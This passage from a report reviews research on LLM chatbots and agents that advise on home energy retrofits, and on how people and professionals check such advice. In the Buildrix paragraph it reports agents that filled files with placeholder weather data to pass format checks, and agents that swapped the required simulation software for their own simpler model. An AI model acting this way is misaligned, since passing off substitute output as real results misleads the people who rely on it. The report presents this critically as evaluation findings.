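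*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* calls this kind of failure "executable but wrong", meaning that the simulation runs but uses the wrong geometry, schedules or assumptions. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), which is about physics simulations, gives the example of an acceptable value assigned to the wrong part of the model.

The best count of such errors comes from factory simulations. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) reports 30 silent errors in 243 models that agents had built. Checking that each model built and ran caught none of them, while eight checks on how the model behaved flagged 16. In half of the errors, the agent stopped two workstations for the operator's break but left the operator assigned to a part, so the simulation counted the break as work. The operator appeared busy 94% of the time instead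 of 88%.

Errors can also enter when an LLM copies facts from documents into a simulation's input file. In *BEMEval-Doc2Schema*, Jia, Fu and Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 the documentation for three test homes. The models filled in 0 to 17% of the fields correctly in HPXML, a detailed format for home energy data. In a simpler format, GPT-5 got 48% right and Gemini 85%, but this was for a different building, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Some of the missed fields were probably blank, which is easier to notice than a wrong value. Both models are now old, and the review of LLMs for heating and cooling cites narrower tests in which LLMs generated EnergyPlus files almost perfectly.

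Newer agents do well on building engineering when they have a clear task and working software. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on eight projects that practicing engineers had already completed, such as calibrating a building model and predicting occupancy. The agents averaged 78 out of 100 and the engineers 84. An agent took 9 minutes on average, compared with 8 to 160 hours for an engineer. Eight tasks is a small sample, and none was to choose a retrofit.

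When the software or data source was missing, some agents produced a plausible substitute. In nine runs of a task that required weather data, agents without network access filled the files with placeholder values. The files passed the format checks and scored 50. In another task, GPT agents replaced EnergyPlus with a simpler model of their own, while Claude agents searched the computer, found a copy of EnergyPlus and scored 100 every time.

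Clearer instructions raised the average score from 27 to 75 on the seven tasks that had both versions. Most failures with the original instructions concerned the form of the answer, such as one combined file instead of seven daily ones, so the increase doesn't mean the engineering became almost three times as good. Writing clear instructions took a median of 65 minutes, and nearly all of the engineers had experience of building agents, so a homeowner would probably find it harder.

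When a system displays each use of a tool, users can more easily notice if the chatbot has substituted something else for the tool's output. *MCP-enabled agentic AI workflow for building energy modelling* describes a chatbot that operates simulation software and shows the user every request it sends. The paper reports that the system cut typical inspection and editing jobs from one or two hours to less than 15 minutes. The user can see whether a simulation ran, but must still judge whether its inputs were right.

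### Fixed formulas and decision software

A full simulation isn't always necessary. Baghaei Daemei (2026), in *A Prototypical Decision-Support Tool for Household Energy Management*, describes a New Zealand web tool that asks a household a few questions and estimates annual savings with fixed formulas. For appliances on standby, the formula is:

saving = devices × kilowatts each × 24 × 365 × electricity price

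The tool calculates the saving at both 3 and 7 watts per device because nobody measured the devices. For eight devices at NZ$0.35 per kWh, the estimates are NZ$74 and NZ$172 a year. The tool caps the high estimate at 45% of the household's annual bill.

In the paper's main example, a household of three or four people pays NZ$250 a month, takes ten-minute showers and has eight old light bulbs. The tool estimates total savings of NZ$690 to NZ$1,144 a year.

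The calculation runs in ordinary code, so the same answers always produce the same result. This removes arithmetic errors and stops the method from changing partway through a conversation. It also makes the assumptions easy to question. The standby formula, for example, counts 24 hours a day, so it overstates the saving for someone who switches devices off only at night. The shower formula uses the price of electricity, which would be wrong for a home that heats its water with gas.

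The ranges may be wrong. The example implies that the household could save 23 to 38% of its NZ$3,000 annual bill, mostly by changing its habits. But the tool's opening screen never shows avoidable spending above 32%, or NZ$960 for this household, so the two estimates can contradict each other. Baghaei Daemei has not calibrated the formulas against measured bills, so the ranges may be as unsupported as single figures would be. Baghaei Daemei also acknowledges that the tool is associated with the author's company.

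For ranking options, Bohanec and colleagues propose starting a DEX model in a chatbot and finishing it in DEXiWin, a program made for the DEX method. The chatbot suggests criteria, gives each one a scale and arranges them in a tree. The user then imports the tree into DEXiWin, writes the if-then rules and scores the options. This would prevent the faults they found in their car-buying test, where ChatGPT replaced the agreed rules with a weighted average.

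To transfer the model to DEXiWin, the researchers asked the chatbot for a file in the program's format. DEXiWin couldn't read the chatbot's file, and giving the chatbot an example didn't help. They succeeded by supplying a formal description of the file's structure and converting the result with a script. This step would put off most homeowners, although the researchers plan to build the conversion into DEXiWin.

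The software applies the rules exactly, but it can't check whether they reflect what the owner wants or whether the prices are current. Bohanec and colleagues have not tested whether people make better decisions with the combined method.

### Giving the chatbot the right documents

Retrieval addresses missing facts more directly. *Grounding Large Language Models (LLMs) in Agency Standards* (Samsami and Sayed, 2026) measured its effect on answers to questions from construction inspectors. Three small or mid-priced models answered 70 questions based on seven public documents, including safety guides, an asphalt specification and drawings for a Connecticut bridge project. The models answered first without any documents, then with five short passages selected by a search program, and then with the whole document. A stronger LLM scored the answers from 1 to 5, and its scores were within one point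 of a licensed engineer's for 83% of the answers in a sample.

| Model | Average score from memory | With passages | With the whole document | Unacceptable answers with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.64 | 4.12 | 4.42 | 7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.74 | 4.17 | 4.45 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.64 | 3.95 | 4.22 | 19% |

When the models answered from memory, 56 to 64% of the answers were unacceptable, meaning they scored 1 or 2 for accuracy. Some of these were refusals, so the figure isn't a rate of false statements. For example, all three models declined to guess the name of the engineer on a drawing. Claude gave the diameter of a safety cable on the bridge as five-eighths of an inch, but the drawings specified three-eighths. All three models answered this question correctly when given the passages.

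Documents helped most where the models could not have learned the content in training. Passages raised the average score from 1.70 to 4.07 for the bridge drawings, but only from 3.82 to 4.61 for a widely published safety quiz. A homeowner's audit report and quotations are also unlikely to have been in the training data, so uploading them should help more than uploading a general guide to insulation.

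The search sometimes missed the right passage. Even with retrieval, Gemini could not name the engineer because the name wasn't in the passages it received, but it found the name when given the whole document. Providing whole documents used about 35 times as much text, and one 247-page manual was too long for the test. A homeowner with a short audit report can upload all of it.

The test was easier than many real questions. The search program didn't have to find which document contained the answer, and the text directly stated the answers to 66 of the 70 questions. A question like "Which upgrade should I do first?" usually has no such answer. Retrieval also improved lists of retrofit measures in Curcio's test, but that doesn't show that it would correct a ranking.

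Extra material can make a capable model perform worse. In Jiang and colleagues' test, adding expert advice to clear instructions lowered the average score from 77 to 74. On a heat pump task, 15 of the 18 runs that received the expert's method followed it step by step and matched the expert's score of 94.4. Eleven runs that examined the errors at each outdoor temperature found an operating mode the expert had missed and scored at least 99.5.

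### Collecting real retrofit costs

Retrieval needs good records, and costs are hard to find in a usable form. In *Every Retrofit is a Snowflake* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues gathered data on commercial and apartment buildings from ten organizations, ending up with 17,456 records of individual retrofit measures from 1,948 buildings. Ordinary scripts extracted 96% of the records from spreadsheets and databases. LLMs extracted the other 691 from 115 audit reports, whose tables and text had no standard layout.

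Three LLMs read each report separately, and a program flagged a record for review if their figures differed by more than 10%. Li and colleagues report that 86% of the 691 records were consistent, but that includes 241 that could not be compared because only one model found them. Two or more models found the other 450, and 99 of those had conflicting figures. Therefore, only 351 records, about half the total, were compared and found consistent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even these could be wrong if the models made the same mistake. They checked about 8% of the LLM-extracted records by hand.

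The costs vary too much for a single typical price to be useful. The median cost of a lighting upgrade was about $1,000 in places of worship and $31,500 in unrefrigerated warehouses. For many types of measure, the 75th-percentile cost was 10 to 100 times the 25th-percentile cost. If a chatbot retrieved a range of $2,000 to $20,000 for a job, the owner would understand the uncertainty better than if it answered "about $9,000", but would still need a quotation.

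The data also shows that a measure's cost is a poor guide to how quickly it pays for itself. Reducing the load from plugged-in equipment had a median cost of about $1,000 but a median payback of 17 years, while lighting paid for itself in about 2.2 years. These paybacks use the savings reported in the audits, and nobody measured the savings after the work. Real records can therefore replace an invented price but still leave an optimistic prediction of savings uncorrected. The set also has no single-family homes, and more than half of its records come from California.

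### Which remedy fixes which fault

| Remedy | Wrong method or arithmetic | Invented or outdated facts | Missing facts about the house | Predicted savings that don't appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on simulated homes | Improves the choice of measures; effect on figures untested | Remains, because prices date from training | Remains | Remains |
| Simulation run by agents | Fixes the arithmetic, but the model may be set up wrongly | Remains if the user or an agent enters them | Reduced if good documents exist | Reduced for current energy use after calibration to bills |
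| Fixed formulas | Fixes the arithmetic, but the formula may be too simple | Remains in the built-in assumptions | Reduced by a few questions to the owner | Remains until somebody checks the formulas against bills |
| Decision software | Applies the agreed rules exactly | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Retrieval of documents | Remains | Reduced if the search finds the right passage | Reduced if a document records them | Remains unless the documents contain measured results |
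| Records of real costs | Remains | Reduced for prices | Remains | Remains if the savings are audit estimates |

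## What must an expert check before anyone acts on the advice?

An expert must check the facts about the building, which a chatbot can't inspect, and the predicted savings, which are hard to judge without training. The owner can do many of the other checks, such as comparing the chatbot's assumptions with an energy bill and redoing the arithmetic. The checks matter more as the project moves from a list of options, which costs nothing to correct, to a contract that may commit the owner to tens of thousands of dollars.

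### Checks from the first list to the contract

| Stage | What a chatbot's answer may be used for | What to check | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First list | Finding candidates and questions to ask | Whether each measure suits the building, and what the list leaves out | The owner for obvious mismatches, a home assessor for the rest |
| Assessment | Preparing for the visit and explaining terms in the report | Insulation, air leakage, damp, ventilation and wiring | An independent assessor, plus an electrician or engineer if there is a hazard |
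| Ranking | Showing which criteria and assumptions affect the order | The owner's priorities, and which jobs have to come first | The owner for priorities, the assessor for the order of work |
| Costs and savings | Deciding whether a measure is worth a closer look | The source of each figure, the owner's bills and the arithmetic | The owner for bills and arithmetic, an assessor or energy modeler for predicted savings |
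| Quotations | Comparing what each one includes | Price, equipment size, exclusions and eligibility for grants | A second contractor, and the office that runs the grant |
| Contract | Explaining clauses in plain language | Specification, payment terms, permits and warranties | The owner, the local building department, and a lawyer if the sum is large |

Ideally, the person who checks the advice has nothing to gain from the answer. An insulation contractor can measure the insulation in an attic accurately but has a reason to recommend more of it.

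Technical knowledge also helps when writing the prompt. In the Oslo study, adding U-values to the prompt improved the answers' grades in 2023, but an owner has to know what a U-value is to supply one.

### Five checks on a payback figure

Suppose a chatbot tells the owner of a gas-heated house that attic insulation will cost $2,400 and save $400 a year, so it will pay for itself in six years. These figures are made up. The cheapest checks come first, so the owner can stop early if the insulation doesn't look worthwhile.

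1. **Trace each figure to a source.** The owner asks where each number came from and opens the pages. The $2,400 turns out to be a national average from a price guide. The $400 is 20% of a heating bill that the chatbot assumed to be $2,000, but the owner's bills show $1,500.
2. **Recompute the payback.** 20% of $1,500 is $300, and 2,400 ÷ 300 = 8 years.
3. **Vary the main inputs.** The owner tries costs from $2,000 to $3,200 and savings from 10 to 25% of the bill. The best case is 2,000 ÷ 375, or 5.3 years. The worst is 3,200 ÷ 150, or 21.3 years.
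4. **Repeat the question.** The owner starts three new conversations and lists the options in a different order each time. Attic insulation comes first twice and air sealing once, so the chatbot's order for these two is unreliable.
5. **Compare with a quotation or a simulation.** A contractor quotes $3,000. An assessor measures the attic and finds 20 cm of insulation, where the chatbot had assumed almost none. The assessor's software predicts a saving of 8%, or $120 a year, and 3,000 ÷ 120 = 25 years.

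The owner could do the first four checks in an evening, and they showed that six years was too optimistic. But it took a visit to discover that the attic was already well insulated, which decided the matter. The final figure was outside the range from step 3 because a range covers only the errors that somebody thought to include, and the owner had not considered that possibility.

The 25-year payback is also a prediction. If the house saved 77% of the predicted amount, as attic insulation did on average in Medicine Hat, the payback would be more than 32 years. The owner would do better to get a quote for air sealing.

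### Do people notice a chatbot's mistakes?

These checks depend on users noticing that something is wrong, and the best evidence on whether they do comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study with 1,298 UK adults, run between August and October 2024.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. For each one, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

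The models did well when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but much of this ability was lost when people used them:

| Who answered | Share of cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The first drop came partly from missing information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left relevant details out of their first message, and only seven of them added more later. The second drop happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants narrowed these to an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

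Participants who used a chatbot chose the best course of action in less than 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group. The models alone chose it in 56.3%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

Some participants received bad advice that they could not easily recognize. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Asking the same question twice might have revealed the problem, but each person saw only one answer. One participant explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

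Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. This is a reason to be cautious about the 400-house test, in which GPT-4o wrote the owners' descriptions.

The study is a limited guide to retrofits. Its participants were paid £2.25 to consider somebody else's symptoms, whereas a homeowner spending $12,000 has time and a strong reason to be careful. The models it tested are also old. Newer ones would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better.

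### Experts also accept wrong advice

Experts know more and so can check an answer better, but this does not fully protect them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians a chatbot that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the chatbot's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

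The chatbot helped overall. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 wrong answers corrected and 23 right answers abandoned. But the physicians' reaction to an answer depended heavily on whether its sources seemed to support it:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the chatbot | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, chatbot right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
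| Physician right, chatbot wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The sample is small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random. A physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it in the source.

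Sources were still a useful signal. The chatbot was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most of the physicians who rated them saw support in at least one source, and on 65.8% of the rest. An assessor or owner who traces a figure therefore needs to check that the page supports that specific figure, for example that it gives this saving for a gas-heated house in a similar climate. A page that only covers attic insulation in general can make a wrong figure look well supported.

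It may help if an assessor inspects the house and writes down recommendations before reading the chatbot's list. But the physicians also committed to an answer first, and some still switched to a worse one.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. It also describes an experiment in which deliberately biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw visual explanations of the AI's reasoning.

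A trial of an image-reading system for lung pathology, which is not a chatbot, found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the system's help. It changed 9.1% of them from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. That is about 15 corrections for every new error, compared with about 5 in the dermatology study. The result also depends on how often the system was wrong, so it doesn't show that pathologists are better at resisting bad advice.

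### How invented sources got into a Deloitte report

A failure in Australia shows what can happen when a professional firm doesn't complete the first of the five checks. In December 2024, the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that enforces welfare rules. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book Rudge had never heard of. The title was outside Crawford's field, and Rudge said it "sounded preposterous" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

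The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released letters that list several kinds of error. The report attributed two books to Crawford that did not exist, and cited a journal article by another academic that did not seem to exist either. A fourth source was real, but the report gave it the wrong title and cited it for a point about software design. According to the journalist's enquiry in the letters, the article argued against overly restrictive conditions on welfare.

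The errors came from a task that looked minor. In a letter that the Department of Finance released, Deloitte explained that staff had used generative AI at the end of the project to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff had given the tools a full list of sources, so comparing the finished citations with that list should have exposed any title that the tools had added. A library search would have exposed the invented books, but somebody would have had to read the misused article to catch that error.

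Deloitte changed its account of how it had reviewed the AI output. On September 2, it wrote that staff had reviewed the output in line with their training and company policy, and had corrected some errors but missed others. In its apology of October 14, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". It maintained that the errors did not affect its findings, but the department had warned that they could undermine the credibility of the analysis. The department demanded the return of the final payment, A$97,587.11, and Deloitte repaid it. This was a little over a fifth of the contract's total value, which CFO Dive reported as about A$440,000.

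The same thing could happen in a retrofit if an assessor measures everything correctly and then uses a chatbot to tidy up the report. The chatbot could change an insulation value or misplace a decimal point, and the error would go out under the assessor's name. The final check therefore has to follow any use of AI.

### What professional bodies require

Professional bodies hold the person who uses the AI responsible for the result. The most detailed rules for building professionals come from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), whose members value, inspect and manage property. Its standard, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025), has applied to all members and regulated firms since March 9, 2026 (RICS, 2026).

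It covers any AI output that has a material impact on a surveyor's service, such as a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault. The surveyor must decide in writing whether the output is reliable enough for its purpose. A named and suitably qualified surveyor must prepare or supervise that decision and accept responsibility for using the output. For the attic insulation example, the decision might look like this:

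| Required content | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | The attic has almost no insulation |
| Concern and reason | The saving may be too high, because nobody has measured the attic |
| What would reduce the concern | A visit to measure the insulation |
| Conclusion | Good enough for deciding whether to book a visit, but not for promising a saving |

RICS firms that produce large numbers of AI outputs must check random samples at regular intervals, but they don't have to examine every output. They remain accountable for all of them. They must also tell clients in writing, before using AI, when and why they will use it. An owner who hires a RICS firm can ask what it decided about an output's reliability, and the firm must explain. RICS expects courts to take its standards into account in legal proceedings.

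US engineers have a stricter rule about how closely they must be involved in a design. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), from the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers, describes an invented case in which an engineer used AI to write a report and draw up plans for groundwater equipment. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but the plans only briefly, and the client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features.

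The board considered the use of AI for the report partly ethical. The engineer had checked the facts but had uploaded the client's confidential information without permission and left out necessary citations. The board found the handling of the plans unethical because the engineer had not kept "responsible charge" of the work. Responsible charge means taking part in the engineering from start to finish and making or directing the decisions, so reviewing a finished drawing is not enough. An owner can't expect an engineer to sign a chatbot's design for a structural change after a quick review.

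The board found that engineers have no general duty to tell clients about their use of AI unless the contract requires it, though it encourages them to do so when AI plays a large part in the work. RICS members must tell their clients. An owner who hires a US engineer may need to ask whether AI was used.

The American Society of Civil Engineers also says in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI can't be held accountable and can't replace the judgment of a licensed engineer.

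These rules bind professionals, so they don't help an owner who asks a chatbot directly and acts on the answer. They may not cover the contractor either, since many insulation and heating installers are neither chartered surveyors nor licensed engineers.

### Who is responsible when nobody has checked?

According to *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator does not oversee general-purpose chatbots, and people who follow their investment tips are not covered if things go wrong. A tool designed specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within the FCA's powers. The FCA was writing about investments rather than home improvements.

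In July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. Of these, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% wrongly expected compensation if the advice was bad. Although 73% knew that AI can be inaccurate and 86% understood the need to check its sources, 38% thought it was fine to make an investment decision based on AI alone. In a separate survey that the FCA commissioned, 40% of consumers knew that they would have no formal recourse after acting on a general-purpose chatbot's advice.

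The rules may change, but probably not soon. The FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) on July 6. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the review recommended that the FCA examine the effect of general-purpose models within three to six months, but did not call for the FCA's powers to be extended immediately.

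On October 19, an FCA official asked chatbot providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial information and advice, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA set no deadline. Another official said the regulator would not push for new legislation, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

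The FCA's statements don't settle who is liable for bad retrofit advice. The owner's best protection is probably the contract with the installer. A contractor may reasonably refuse to guarantee a saving on bills, which depend on the weather and on how people use the house. The contractor can more easily commit to something measurable, such as the depth of insulation, the air leakage after the work or the output of a heat pump. If the chatbot's calculation assumed a value for one of these, the owner can ask the contractor to write that value into the contract.

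### When is an unchecked chatbot better than the alternative?

Many homeowners never consult an independent expert and rely on neighbors or contractors. Expert advice also has faults, as the British assessments and the studies of energy bills showed. It would be unfair to compare a chatbot with a perfect adviser they would never have hired.

An unchecked chatbot is probably better than a single sales visit for getting a first list of options. A window company is unlikely to suggest attic insulation, but a chatbot usually will. The chatbot can also explain an unfamiliar term in a quotation or suggest questions for the contractor.

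The case for using a chatbot is weaker when the alternative is an ordinary web search. In Bean and colleagues' study, people who used their normal sources did at least as well as people with a chatbot. This may not be true of retrofits or current models. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning homeowners to a chatbot, a web search or a contractor's visit, and comparing their choices with an independent assessment.

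Checking also costs money and time, so it isn't worthwhile for every decision. A rough estimate of its value is:

value of a check = chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check finds the mistake × loss avoided

Suppose an assessment costs $400 and would find half of all mistakes. If there is a 20% chance that a $12,000 heat pump is the wrong choice, and the mistake would cost the owner $5,000, the assessment is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $500, slightly more than its price. With $150 of draft-proofing, the owner can lose at most about $150, so at the same 20% chance of a mistake the assessment is worth no more than about $15, and the owner may as well try the draft-proofing without paying for one.

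This calculation leaves out safety. If a house has a gas appliance that draws its air from the room, sealing drafts can cause exhaust fumes to spill indoors. Covering old wiring with insulation can start a fire. A qualified person should check for such hazards even when the job costs very little.

An owner who can't afford a full assessment can get part of the benefit from last year's bills and from contractors' quotes, which are often free. It is more useful to ask an insulation contractor and a heating contractor than two of the same kind, because each has a reason to point out weaknesses in the other's proposal. The owner can use the chatbot to list the points where the contractors disagree, then pay an assessor or engineer to settle only those that would change the decision.
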